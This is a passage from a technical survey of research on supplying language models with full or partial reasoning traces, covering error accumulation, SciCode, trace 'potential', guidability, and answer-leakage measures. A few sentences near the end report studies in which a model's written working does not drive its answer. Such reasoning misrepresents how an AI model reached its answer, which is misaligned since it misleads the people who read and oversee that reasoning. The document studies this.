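The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their values, and adds them to a running total that starts at zero. In the paper's example, the first two words, "alarm" and "coach", have the values 88 and −31, so the total after the first turn is 57. The next two, "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), bring the total to −39. The model is therefore given both the knowledge it needs, in the dictionary, and the plan, in the sequence of words.

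The researchers first gave Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models one word per turn and required an immediate answer. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models in both families lasted more turns, even though the task requires no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

In about 10% of cases, the model broke the required format rather than making an arithmetic mistake, and Qwen3-8B did so more often. It tended to write out a sum such as "39 + 51 = 90", which the researchers counted as an error because they allowed only the total.

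Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up a word's value and at adding two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep the running total, they did much better than on the full task, but their accuracy still declined slowly. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in updating the total while also looking up values. Du and colleagues found something similar with long prompts, where a model could recite the facts and reason from them but often failed to do both together.

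The paper counts lookup as part of execution, although in a stage-by-stage diagnosis a wrong lookup would be a retrieval failure. Neither label fits well, because the errors appear mainly when the model has to look up values and keep track of the total at the same time.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula for *H* assumes that errors are independent and that the error rate stays constant. Sinha and colleagues say they use these assumptions only for illustration, and their own results contradict both. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, and accuracy on this measure still fell as the task went on. If per-turn accuracy were constant, it would have to be only about 95.5% from the start for the running total to be right less than half the time by turn 15, but Qwen3-32B was close to perfect on its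 first turn.

The decline had two likely causes, the growing length of the conversation and the buildup of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate them, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, in the same format, and controlled how many were wrong. They then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which the researchers attribute to length. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. One possible explanation is that a language model learns to continue text with whatever is most likely to come next, and a conversation full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

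Model size affected the two causes differently. Very large non-thinking models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the researchers added errors to it. Success after receiving a correct history, which works much like a partial trace, may therefore overstate how well a model would do after writing the history itself.

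The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking turned on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models did not refer back to earlier answers in their reasoning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete the task instead of continuing the pattern, or that removing the thinking from earlier turns weakens the influence of those turns. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

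For a model without thinking, keeping only the most recent turns reduced the problem, but this works only because the running total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. Asking models to check their earlier answers did not solve the problem. The checking took up space in the conversation and introduced new errors.

Self-conditioning may also occur outside this artificial task. The researchers reviewed failed runs that others had annotated on three benchmarks for AI agents, and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. But deciding whether one mistake led to another in such runs is subjective, which is why the researchers studied a running total.

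In these experiments, dependence between errors makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts, but it can also make them easier. A model that notices and corrects a mistake violates the assumption that every error is fatal, and in Ding and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 did far better on long computations than a constant error rate would allow. The formula shows how quickly small errors add up, but it can't reliably predict success on a long task from accuracy on a short one.

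### How many steps fit in one answer

Thinking also changed how much work a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once and searched for the largest number of words they could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without intermediate reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six words. The table shows the results for four reasoning models, with the error rate per step that would produce each result if every step were equally reliable.

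| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These implied error rates include the effect of any self-correction, because a reasoning model can check its sums before giving the total. They also apply only to this task, since a model's execution accuracy depends on what it is executing. If Gemini 2.5 Pro made one error in 540 moves, it would solve about 62% of eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that it failed consistently at about that size. On the large River Crossing puzzles, by contrast, even a 90% success rate over 200 moves would require an error rate of about 1 in 1,900.

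Because the order of addition doesn't matter, a model could in principle add many numbers at once instead of one after another, and future models might learn this shortcut. Sinha and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which models multiply 2 × 2 matrices, where order does matter. Models that had to answer immediately could not multiply even two matrices, while models that reasoned first did much better.

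All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the number of disks or steps at which they fail is not a guide to where current systems fail.

### Background knowledge in scientific programming

Puzzles and running totals are convenient because the whole method fits in a prompt. In research, the method often combines specialised knowledge with a derivation. *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 80 research problems in the natural sciences and mathematics, divided into 338 smaller programming tasks. Each problem has test cases and a correct solution, and scientists wrote background text with the relevant knowledge and reasoning for tasks that need it. Researchers can give the model this background or withhold it, and can let the model build on its own earlier code or on the correct solutions.

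In the standard setting, a model builds on its own code and doesn't receive the background, which contains an expert's knowledge and reasoning steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.0% of the smaller tasks in this setting and 4.6% of the full problems, which require every part to be right. With the background, it solved 35.4% and 12.3%. The background thus eliminated only about 13% of its failures on the smaller tasks. Tian and colleagues took this as evidence that the benchmark is hard even when it mainly tests writing code.

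Their test of correct earlier solutions is harder to interpret. Accuracy on a task generally rose with the number of correct earlier solutions the model was given, then fell when there were more than nine. But the tasks with eight earlier solutions are not the same tasks as those with two, so the comparison mixes the effect of the solutions with differences in difficulty. Testing the model on the same task with its own earlier code and then with the correct code would separate the two.

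Two years later, in *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark's 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which could cause it to reject a correct solution. For instance, one reference answer had the wrong sign, and some tests required more precision than ordinary computer arithmetic can deliver. Hu and colleagues removed one problem that had no unique answer, corrected the rest, and ran the same models on both versions with the background supplied. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the smaller tasks rose from 58.2% to 98.3%.

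Almost all of the original 42% residual error came from tests that rejected correct answers, not from a failure to carry out a known method. The same defects were present in 2024, so they may also partly explain why the background had only a weak effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

On the corrected benchmark, the background makes a large difference. Hu and colleagues report scores with and without it for five models.

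| Model | Smaller tasks, no background | With background | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 95.1% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.9% | 92.3% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.5% | 97.2% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 68.1% | 90.2% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 62.8% | 83.7% | 56% |

When given the background, these models solve most of the tasks they fail without it, which is the opposite of the Tower of Hanoi result. The tasks are short enough that small execution errors have little chance to add up, and the models often don't already know the method.

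The errors are not independent here either. GPT-5.5 solved 65.6% of the full problems without the background. A full problem has about 4.5 parts on average, so if each part failed independently 17.4% of the time, the model would probably solve fewer than half of the full problems. Its errors must be concentrated in certain problems, as one would expect if it lacks the knowledge for some topics but not others.

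Hu and colleagues studied what the background contributes by examining 31 tasks that at least two of three strong models failed without it and passed with it. Some failures came from gaps in knowledge. In a task on light scattering, for example, the models used the wrong value for the momentum the light transfers. In another task, on the forces between nanoparticles held by light, each of the three models made a different mistake in a long derivation.

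The models also failed some tasks when they already had the information they needed. One task specified an unusual form of an equation, and all three models replaced it with the textbook version. The background helped by repeating what the question already contained. In a task on simulating molecules, the models used the correct method but made bookkeeping errors, such as halving a time step twice, and the background served as a check on their code. Because supplying a method can also prevent mistakes in carrying it out, even a large gain does not prove that the model lacked the method.

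## How much of a correct trace does a model need?

A full gold trace, like the background text in SciCode, gives several kinds of help at once. A researcher can learn more by giving the model only the start of the trace, letting it continue, and repeating this with longer and longer portions. The point at which the score rises suggests where the model had been getting stuck.

Suppose a solution has four steps, which a model completes with probabilities of 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 (the numbers are invented). Unaided, it succeeds 13% of the time, the product of all four. It succeeds 16% of the time with the first step supplied, 81% with the first two, and 90% with the first three. Supplying the full trace would show only a rise from 13% to 100%. Supplying one more step at a time shows that the second step is the hardest. Dividing the success rate without that step by the rate with it (0.16 / 0.81)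 gives the model's chance of completing it, about 0.2.

This calculation assumes that the model has to take these steps in this order, and that supplying one step doesn't affect its skill at the others. Longer openings sometimes hurt, because an opening also commits the model to a particular approach. The calculation doesn't allow for this, since no step has more than a 100% chance of success and supplying one therefore can't lower the result.

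### The potential of a partial trace

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, a study from Apple, call a model's chance of success from a given point the potential of the partial trace:

pot(*c*; *q*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *q*, *c*).

Here *q* is the question, *c* is the partial trace, and *Y* is 1 if the model reaches the correct answer when it continues from *c*. To estimate the potential, the researchers let the model continue from the same point 128 times and take the share of correct answers. When the true value is 50%, this estimate has a standard error of about 4.4 points. They also subtract the length of the partial trace from the model's 32,000-token limit, so that a longer partial trace doesn't give the model a larger total budget. Measuring 20 points along a 10,000-token trace takes about 12.8 million tokens (128 continuations × 20 points × an average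 of 5,000 remaining tokens).

A sharp rise in the potential means the trace has just completed a step at which the model often fails. If the potential stays flat, the model can reliably do that part itself, although the part may still be necessary. A drop means the text has made success less likely.

Bachmann and colleagues illustrate a rise with a problem from the 1989 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It asks for the square root of 28 · 29 · 30 · 31 + 1, and becomes easy with the identity

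*n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3) + 1 = (*n*² + 3*n* + 1)².

With *n* = 28, the root is 784 + 84 + 1 = 869. If a model seldom produces the identity on its own, its potential should be low just before the identity appears in the trace and high just after. But a model that can reliably multiply the numbers and take the root doesn't need the identity, so its potential would hardly change. Which step is hard therefore depends on the model, even when every mathematician would pick the same one.

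Qwen2.5-7B's measured potential rises and falls as it works on a problem about the dimensions of a box. It drops sharply when the model tries a standard inequality that turns out not to help, which the researchers call a tangent. It recovers when the model finds a symmetry and again when it finds the root of a cubic equation. They call these rises insights. The last sharp rise comes from simple arithmetic, easier than calculations the model had just done reliably. They call a rise with no obvious conceptual cause a jump. In another trace, the jump comes at the word "corresponding", perhaps because it leads the model to write down concrete values instead of calculating further.

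In a third example, a Qwen2.5 model sets up two equations, simplifies them and solves for one unknown, but its potential rises only slightly. The potential rises sharply when the model substitutes that value to find the other unknown. Bachmann and colleagues infer that the model does not struggle with the first part, but we doubt that a small rise shows this. If a model completes the first part 30% of the time and the second 20% of the time, its potential starts at 6%, rises to 20% after the first part and reaches 100% after the second. The first part adds only 14 points, although the model fails at it 70% of the time. A hard step late in the trace limits how high the potential can rise before it, so the ratio of successive values is a better guide to difficulty than the difference.

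The researchers also counted these patterns in six models' correct traces on the 2024 AIME, dividing each trace into 20 parts. Depending on the model, 36% to 62% of the traces contained a rise of at least 40 points from one part to the next, and 5% to 41% contained a total drop of at least 30 points. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain either pattern. But the count doesn't separate insights from jumps, because it is based only on the size of the rise.

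The finding that only 15% to 45% of the traces rise steadily is less reliable. A trace counts as steady if the potential never drops by more than 10 points in one step. If a model's true potential stayed at 50% throughout, sampling error alone would produce such a drop in about two of every three traces.

Bachmann and colleagues prove that, on average, the potential must rise along traces that end in a correct answer. Text raises the potential when it is more common in successful attempts than in failed ones, so successful attempts contain more of it. Because the researchers selected traces that ended correctly, a rising average curve is not evidence of good reasoning. In 20% of the correct traces by Qwen2.5-1.5B, the potential was still below 5% shortly before the end, which suggests a lucky guess. Such traces would make poor gold traces.

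### Continuing a stronger model's trace

Those curves follow each model's own attempts. Bachmann and colleagues also gave weaker models the openings of stronger models' traces, which is closer to a gold-trace experiment.

In one version, the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B continued raw reasoning from Qwen3-32B or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on 2025 AIME problems. In the other, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are not reasoning models, continued solutions to 2024 AIME problems by the much larger Qwen3-235B. The researchers gave these two models only the clean summaries that Qwen3-235B wrote after reasoning at length.

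Scores rose in both versions with as little as 20% of the trace, and the weaker models answered questions they had not solved before. Qwen3-0.6B benefited more from Qwen3-32B's traces than from GPT-OSS-20B's, but it improved with both. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that models largely share the mechanisms behind chain-of-thought reasoning.

The evidence comes from 30 problems a year, so each problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points of that year's score. The researchers also do not report checking whether the openings already contained the answer.

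### Guidance on questions a model can't solve

Li and Goyal (2025) used a similar design in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* and got a much less encouraging result. They asked whether several models could work on one shared line of reasoning. Their guidability test measures whether a model can build on the correct beginning of a stronger model's reasoning.

The researchers first ran each model eight times on 1,507 mathematics questions and, for each one, kept the questions it solved at most once. Three stronger models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B, supplied the traces. The researchers placed the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a trace at the start of the tested model's thinking and let the model continue from there. They tested ten models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, leaving out five stronger ones that failed too few questions.

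The results cover two sets of questions. Each model's own set contains the questions it had failed, while the shared set contains only questions that all ten models had failed. The table averages the results over the ten models.

| Opening supplied | Shared set solved | Own set solved | Own-set openings that contain the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.9% | 15.0% | 6.1% |
| 40% | 4.6% | 22.6% | 12.5% |
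| 60% | 7.6% | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| 80% | 10.4% | 38.9% | 33.3% |

Averaged over the four lengths, the best model solved 9.2% of the shared set. Models solved between 19.7% and 35.0% of their own sets. Li and Goyal conclude that models fail to use guidance on problems beyond their abilities.

On average, 18.6% of the own-set openings already contained the correct answer, so the low scores may overstate what the models did with the reasoning. Li and Goyal report that models often failed to recognise a correct argument, rejected the answer they had been given and switched to a wrong approach. Their totals give only a minimum for how often this happened. With 80% of the trace, R1-Qwen-1.5B had the answer in 46.2% of cases and solved 43.0%, so it must have failed with the answer available in at least 3% of cases. The true figure is higher if it solved any cases where the trace did not contain the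 answer.

Scores were higher in coding, where each of seven models solved between 36.2% and 56.4% of its own problem set. To find out how much of this came from the supplied text alone, Li and Goyal made the models answer right after the opening, without further reasoning. They conclude that models cannot genuinely continue the reasoning, because with longer openings most models did at least as well when forced to answer. Their figures don't quite support this. With 80% of the trace, forcing an answer matched or beat further reasoning for only three of the seven models. With 20%, OpenThinker3-1.5B solved 29.4% of its problems when it could continue reasoning and only 10.4% when it could not.

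### Recovering from a distraction

Li and Goyal's recoverability test instead inserts misleading text to see whether the model can recover. Using questions that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts, they interrupted each model's own correct reasoning with a passage that model had written about a different question. The passage began with "Wait. Let me think", as if the model were correcting itself.

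The models still solved 74.9% of these mathematics questions on average, but their results varied widely and had little to do with ordinary benchmark scores. AM-Thinking-32B, the strongest model on the mathematics benchmarks, recovered 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%.

The distracting passage did the most harm at the start of the reasoning. R1-Qwen-32B recovered 21.0% of the time when the passage came first, and 70.5% of the time when it came after the first fifth of the model's own reasoning. Models tend to restate the question in their first paragraph. When Li and Goyal kept that paragraph and put the passage after it, R1-Qwen-32B recovered 74.5% of the time.

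This is a problem for guidability too, because those openings also replace the model's own first paragraph. The effect may be small, though, because a stronger model's trace usually restates the same question.

The scores don't show a simple trade-off between recovery and guidability, even though a model that ignored all inserted text would recover every time and gain nothing from guidance. OpenThinker3-7B recovered 85.6% of the time and had nearly the highest guidability on the shared set (9.1%). LIMO-32B had about the same guidability (8.8%) but recovered only 29.3% of the time.

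### Why the two studies disagree

Bachmann and colleagues found that a fifth of a correct trace already helps, while Li and Goyal found that even four-fifths helps little on hard questions. The studies differ in several ways, and each controlled for things the other did not.

| | Bachmann and colleagues | Li and Goyal |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | All problems in one year's AIME | Those with at most one success in eight tries |
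| Supplied text | Raw traces or clean summaries | Raw traces |
| Answer already in the opening | No check reported | Counted for each length |
| Unfamiliar style of reasoning | Compared two model families as sources | Compared three sources, and tested questions the model always solves |
| New unaided attempts at the selected questions | Not needed, since they selected none | None reported |

The choice of questions probably matters most. With the same guides and lengths, R1-Llama-8B solved 35.0% of its own set but only 8.7% of the shared set. All the models scored at least 98% with guidance on questions they could always solve alone. An ordinary benchmark contains all these kinds of question, and a hint can help most on the ones a model solves occasionally. The shared set leaves out nearly all of those.

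Li and Goyal take the 98% as evidence that an unfamiliar style of reasoning is not the obstacle. It does show that text from another model doesn't stop the models from answering easy questions correctly. But they can answer those questions without using the guidance, so the result doesn't show that they can follow another model's argument when they need to.

The early gains are less likely to come from openings that already contain the answer. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut traces into ten parts and tested twelve pairs of models, including Qwen3-0.6B with GPT-OSS-20B's traces. The weaker model received the opening of the other model's trace and either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning. On AIME problems, when it had to answer immediately, 94.5% of its first successes came once the trace had stated the answer. When it could continue, 88.1%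 came before that point. A partial trace can therefore help without stating the answer, though whether models reason from a complete trace is a separate question.

The 88.1% warrants some caution, because a first success can be luck. Cheng and colleagues scored the most common of five answers. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 16% chance of getting at least three of five attempts right. Given five successive openings that did not help at all, it would still have a 59% chance of a "first success" at one of them.

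The researchers also looked at 494 cases in which a model failed without help and first succeeded when given an opening of the trace that stopped before the answer. A model used as a classifier labelled 235 of these openings as mainly supplying an approach and 234 as supplying concrete progress, such as a derived equation. Its labels matched the researchers' own judgement in 42 of the 50 cases they checked. If the labels are roughly right, early help is about as likely to save the model some of the work as to show it a method.

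How much a model gains from part of a trace also depends on the trace's form. A clean summary has no dead ends, so its first fifth probably sets up an approach that works. A raw trace may spend its first fifth on a tangent, or it may complete a first attempt there and use the rest for checking. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that on 68% to 75% of problems, the model succeeded with part of a trace but then failed when given more of it, and that the most useful steps came early.

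In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) reworded reference solutions to leave out the answer, then gave families of models the opening of each solution. Accuracy changed little until a model had most of the solution. When the researchers instead showed a random selection of words from the entire solution, accuracy rose steadily. Such a selection gives some information about every step, including the final steps that an opening omits. This makes it doubtful that 20% of a trace is generally enough, even when the trace is clean.

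### Does the model family matter?

Bachmann and colleagues found that traces transferred better within the Qwen3 family. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also concluded in *Reasoning Relay* that models continue reasoning from their own family more reliably. They used 5,000 competition problems and cut traces by Google's Gemma-3-4B and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B at three points, based on the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words. They then had a smaller model from each family continue the traces.

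| Model that continues | Source of the opening | No opening | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-4B | 36.3% | 41.8% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | LLaMA-3.1-70B | 36.3% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B | 47.8% | 43.6% | 53.2% | 63.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | LLaMA-3.1-70B | 47.8% | 42.2% | 46.3% | 50.1% |

The quality of the traces explains these scores better. LLaMA-3.1-8B did better with Gemma's openings than with those of its own family at all three points, so Gemma's traces were more useful. The traces were also not always correct. The complete traces led to the right answer 68% of the time for Gemma-3-4B and 61% for LLaMA-3.1-70B. A small model given the start of a wrong argument may do worse than it would alone, which may be why the shortest openings lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's score.

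Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, had two small models continue traces from 12 reasoning models, all of which had reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its traces ranked eleventh for how much they helped. GPT-OSS-20B's traces ranked ninth, while those of two small Qwen3 models ranked fifth and sixth. The rankings were similar for both small models, and excluding openings that contained the answer changed them little. Neither small model belongs to the GPT-OSS or Qwen family, so the advantage of Qwen3-32B's traces in Bachmann and colleagues' experiment may come from how GPT-OSS writes rather than from a special fit between Qwen models.

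Li and Goyal's results don't show a consistent family effect either. Qwen3-1.7B was trained partly on outputs from Qwen3-235B, yet it scored 25.6% with guidance from that model and 33.4% with guidance from DeepSeek-R1. The question sets differed somewhat between guides, so the comparison is approximate.

### Regression to the mean in selected questions

Some of the improvement on Li and Goyal's selected questions would have appeared without any guidance, because of regression to the mean. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's solve rate, so selecting questions with low scores also selects some on which the model was unlucky. The model is likely to score higher on those questions when it tries them again.

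If a model's true solve rate on a question is *p*, it will succeed at most once in eight attempts with probability

(1 − *p*)⁸ + 8*p*(1 − *p*)⁷.

This is 81% when *p* is 0.1, 50% when *p* is 0.2 and 26% when *p* is 0.3. The selected set will therefore include many questions the model can sometimes solve.

How much the score rises on new unaided attempts depends on how difficulty is spread across the questions. If all solve rates from 0 to 100% are equally common, the model will have solved the selected questions 6.25% of the time in the first eight attempts, but its expected solve rate on new attempts is 15%. Li and Goyal's ten models also average 15% on their own sets when given 20% of a trace. If instead half of all the questions are impossible for the model and solve rates on the rest are evenly spread, the expected solve rate on new attempts is only about 3%. Li and Goyal report no new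 unaided attempts at the selected questions, so we can't tell how much of the 15% came from the guidance.

The shared set is much safer in this respect. If the models' attempts are independent, a question that each of the ten models solves 20% of the time would pass all ten filters only about once in a thousand times. The low scores on that set are therefore more reliable, but they apply only to questions far beyond all ten models.

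Selecting problems based on more failed attempts leaves fewer that the model can solve without help, but it doesn't exclude them all. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a model failed all 128 attempts at each of a set of problems. In 128 new attempts without help, the same method solved about 19% of them at least once. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), three separate runs of one untrained model, with 128 attempts at each AIME problem, left 25, 21 and 22 problems unsolved. Only ten problems remained unsolved when the attempts from all three runs were pooled.

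These figures count problems solved at least once, so a single success is enough to change them. Regression to the mean would add little to an average score after such strict selection, because a problem solved in three of 128 attempts has a solve rate of only 2.3%. It matters more for the claim that a partial trace lets a model solve "previously unsolvable" problems. Bachmann and colleagues' accuracy curves cover every problem in the set, so selection can't explain why they rise. But if a model solves a problem with 20% of a trace after failing it before, it might have solved that problem anyway with more attempts.

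## Does the model reason from the supplied trace or pick the answer out of it?

Because of answer leakage, a model that receives a full solution can score well without following the argument.

It takes very little text to give an answer away. One of StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions asks whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A researcher could supply any of these texts with it:

- Facts: "Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses."
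- Facts and answer: the same facts, followed by "The answer is True."
- Restatement: "Chuck Norris could ride a horse."
- Answer alone: "The answer is True."

With the facts alone, the model still has to conclude that Chuck Norris, as a person, can ride. The other texts all give away the answer. The restatement does this without using the word "true", so a search for that word would miss the leak.

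Leakage is hard to define because any complete argument points to its conclusion. Someone who read only the three facts could probably guess the question and answer it. If a reader can predict the answer from an explanation alone, the explanation may leak the answer, or it may be a good argument.

### Measures of answer leakage

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to separate what an explanation adds from how much it gives away the answer. They measured how much an explanation helps an observer, the small language model T5-Base, predict the answer the explanation supports. During training, they randomly left out either the question or the explanation so that the observer learned to predict the answer from either one alone.

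The observer then makes three predictions for each item: from the question and explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. If the last prediction is right, the explanation counts as leaking. Within each group, leaking and non-leaking, the researchers subtract the observer's accuracy with the question alone from its accuracy with both texts. The score is the plain average of the two gains,

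LAS = (*G*₁ + *G*₀) / 2,

where *G*₁ is the gain for leaking explanations and *G*₀ the gain for the rest.

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and these raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 100%. The other ten lower its accuracy from 50% to 40%. The overall gain is 26 points, but the adjusted score is only (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 points.

Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and about 97% in e-SNLI leak the answer. Earlier classifiers had reached accuracies close to these figures on the same datasets without seeing the question. With human explanations, the observer was right 90.1% of the time on CoS-E and 98.4% on e-SNLI, but the gains after adjusting for leakage were only 14.7 and 4.3 points.

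The adjustment is only partial because leaking explanations still determine half the score, and their gain may come entirely from the stated answer. On e-SNLI, the other half depends on about 3% of the explanations. Lucky guesses also count as leaks. With three options, an observer would guess right about a third of the time even if the explanation gave no information.

Three of the researchers played the observer on 600 items. They agreed with the model about leakage on 78% of the items, and most disagreements were leaks the model had missed. Separately, crowd workers rated the quality of explanations without knowing their source. Leakage predicted these ratings better than helpfulness to the observer did. Researchers who ask people to pick the best explanations as gold traces may therefore get the leakiest ones.

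The score also can't be calculated if every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is then empty. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a three-stage method to make the observer ignore the words that give the answer away.

1. A very simple model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. The researchers work out which words influenced its predictions most and mark these as possible leaks. They use a weak model on purpose, because it can't learn to reason and has to rely on giveaway words.
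2. A second model rewrites the marked words to suit each possible answer. "The answer is True" might get a counterpart that ends in "False", while the facts about people and horses should mostly stay the same.
3. A third model learns to answer from the question and all versions of the rationale. The correct answer is the same in every version, so the giveaway words no longer predict it. A penalty during training also discourages the model from relying on anything that helps in one version but not in another.

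The RORA score is the average of

log *p*(answer | question, rationale) − log *p*(answer | question),

where the second term comes from a model trained without rationales. The table shows the scores for the four kinds of text on StrategyQA, along with two measures that do not correct for leakage. The accuracy column uses a measure called rationale quality, which *REV* (2022) describes as the average difference in accuracy with and without the rationale.

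| Text supplied | Gain in accuracy | Gain in log probability, uncorrected | RORA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 13.8 points | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| Facts and answer | 40.6 points | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Restatement | 37.6 points | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| Answer alone | 40.6 points | 0.673 | 0.038 |

Adding "The answer is True" or its opposite to the facts almost tripled the gain in accuracy. That sentence alone did just as well, so the facts added nothing once the answer was there. The maximum gain over a coin toss on a yes-or-no question is ln 2, or 0.693, and the answer alone came close to that. RORA gives the facts nearly the same score with and without the answer, and scores the other two texts much lower.

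The value of a rationale also depends on which model reads it. When Jiang and colleagues used a stronger model as the final reader, the score for the same human-written facts rose from 0.115 to 0.381. With the original reader, rationales by GPT-4 scored 0.283, more than twice the score of the human-written facts. The human rationales list facts without spelling out the steps between them, so a weak reader may be unable to use them even though they are correct and sufficient.

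On multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the human explanations in CoS-E scored 0.398, barely more than restatements of the question and answer (0.325). ECQA, a newer set of human explanations for the same benchmark, scored 1.30. A defect in the CoS-E data may explain part of the difference. Jiang and colleagues used version 1.11, and Hase and colleagues had warned that about 20% of the explanations in version 1.1 were duplicates unrelated to the question.

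RORA does not check whether a rationale is true, and its scores for individual rationales correlate only moderately with human judgements (0.36). Both measures rely on small models trained on rationales, so they can show that a trace leaks the answer, but not whether a large model without that training uses the leaked answer. Testing that requires changing the trace or the prompt and seeing what happens to the model's answer.

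### Correct working and false hints

Bao and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and other models from 2023, either supplying gold traces or corrupting the model's own working. For mathematics, they replaced numbers with random ones, and for logic puzzles, they negated the last third of the statements. In other runs, they kept the reasoning fixed and either reworded the instruction or added a hint to it that began "I think the correct answer is" and gave a wrong answer.

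| Task (GPT-3.5) | Own reasoning | Own reasoning, corrupted | Golden reasoning | Golden reasoning and false hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 74.2% | 1.8% | 100% | 100% |
| ProofWriter (logical deduction) | 52.0% | 42.7% | 77.7% | 65.0% |
| Multiplication, three digits | 45.4% | 0% | 63.8% | 48.8% |
| Addition, six digits | 78.2% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 19.8% |

On addition problems, neither correct nor corrupted working made much difference, but one false sentence in the instruction cut the score from 76.8% to 19.8% even though the model had the correct working. GPT-3.5 didn't need the working, since it scored 96.2% when it had to give the sum immediately. Bao and colleagues checked the working it wrote itself and found a wrong calculation followed by the right sum in 65% of cases. The model evidently got the sum from the question, and the false sentence interfered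 with that.

The size of the gain on the other tasks may depend on how much calculation the golden reasoning leaves to the model. We would expect the perfect score on 500 word problems if the working already contains the final number, as worked solutions usually do. The working for a multiplication gives the partial products, which the model still has to add up. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 correctly worked out 3,432, 17,160 and 514,800 for 858 × 624, then gave their sum as 533,392 instead of 535,392. GPT-3.5 had more left to calculate in multiplication, so its lower score there with golden reasoning is not evidence that it follows arguments less well on that task.

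From these tests, Bao and colleagues infer one of four causal structures for each combination of model and task, in which the answer depends on the reasoning, the instruction, both or neither.

| Structure | New reasoning changes the answer | New instruction changes the answer, with the reasoning fixed | GPT-3.5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | GSM8K, FOLIO |
| Common cause | No | Yes | Addition |
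| Full connection | Yes | Yes | Multiplication, ProofWriter, LogiQA |
| Isolation | No | No | None |

In a causal chain, which is the ideal, the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning. Under a common cause, the instruction shapes both the reasoning and the answer, but the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning. Bao and colleagues call this explaining rather than reasoning. A full connection mixes explaining and reasoning. In isolation, the answer comes straight from the question or is random. Across four models and six tasks, the full connection was the most common structure, appearing in 10 of 24 combinations, while the causal chain appeared in only four.

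These labels depend on whether an effect is statistically significant, which makes them less informative than the scores. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both receive the label "causal chain" on GSM8K, but corrupting the numbers lowered GPT-3.5's score by 72 points and GPT-4's by only 1.6, which was not significant. GPT-4 got the label because golden reasoning raised its score from 94.8% to 100%, and it could have achieved that by copying answers. The labels also depend on the number of questions. With GPT-3.5's own reasoning, a false hint lowered the score by 2.5 points on FOLIO, which has 204 questions, and this did not count as an effect, but a smaller drop of 1.7 points on 600 ProofWriter questions did.

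Negating statements at the beginning or in the middle of a logical argument hardly changed the answers, so the researchers chose to negate statements at the end, which did change them. This hints that the models were relying on the last few statements, where the conclusion usually is.

### Shuffling the argument

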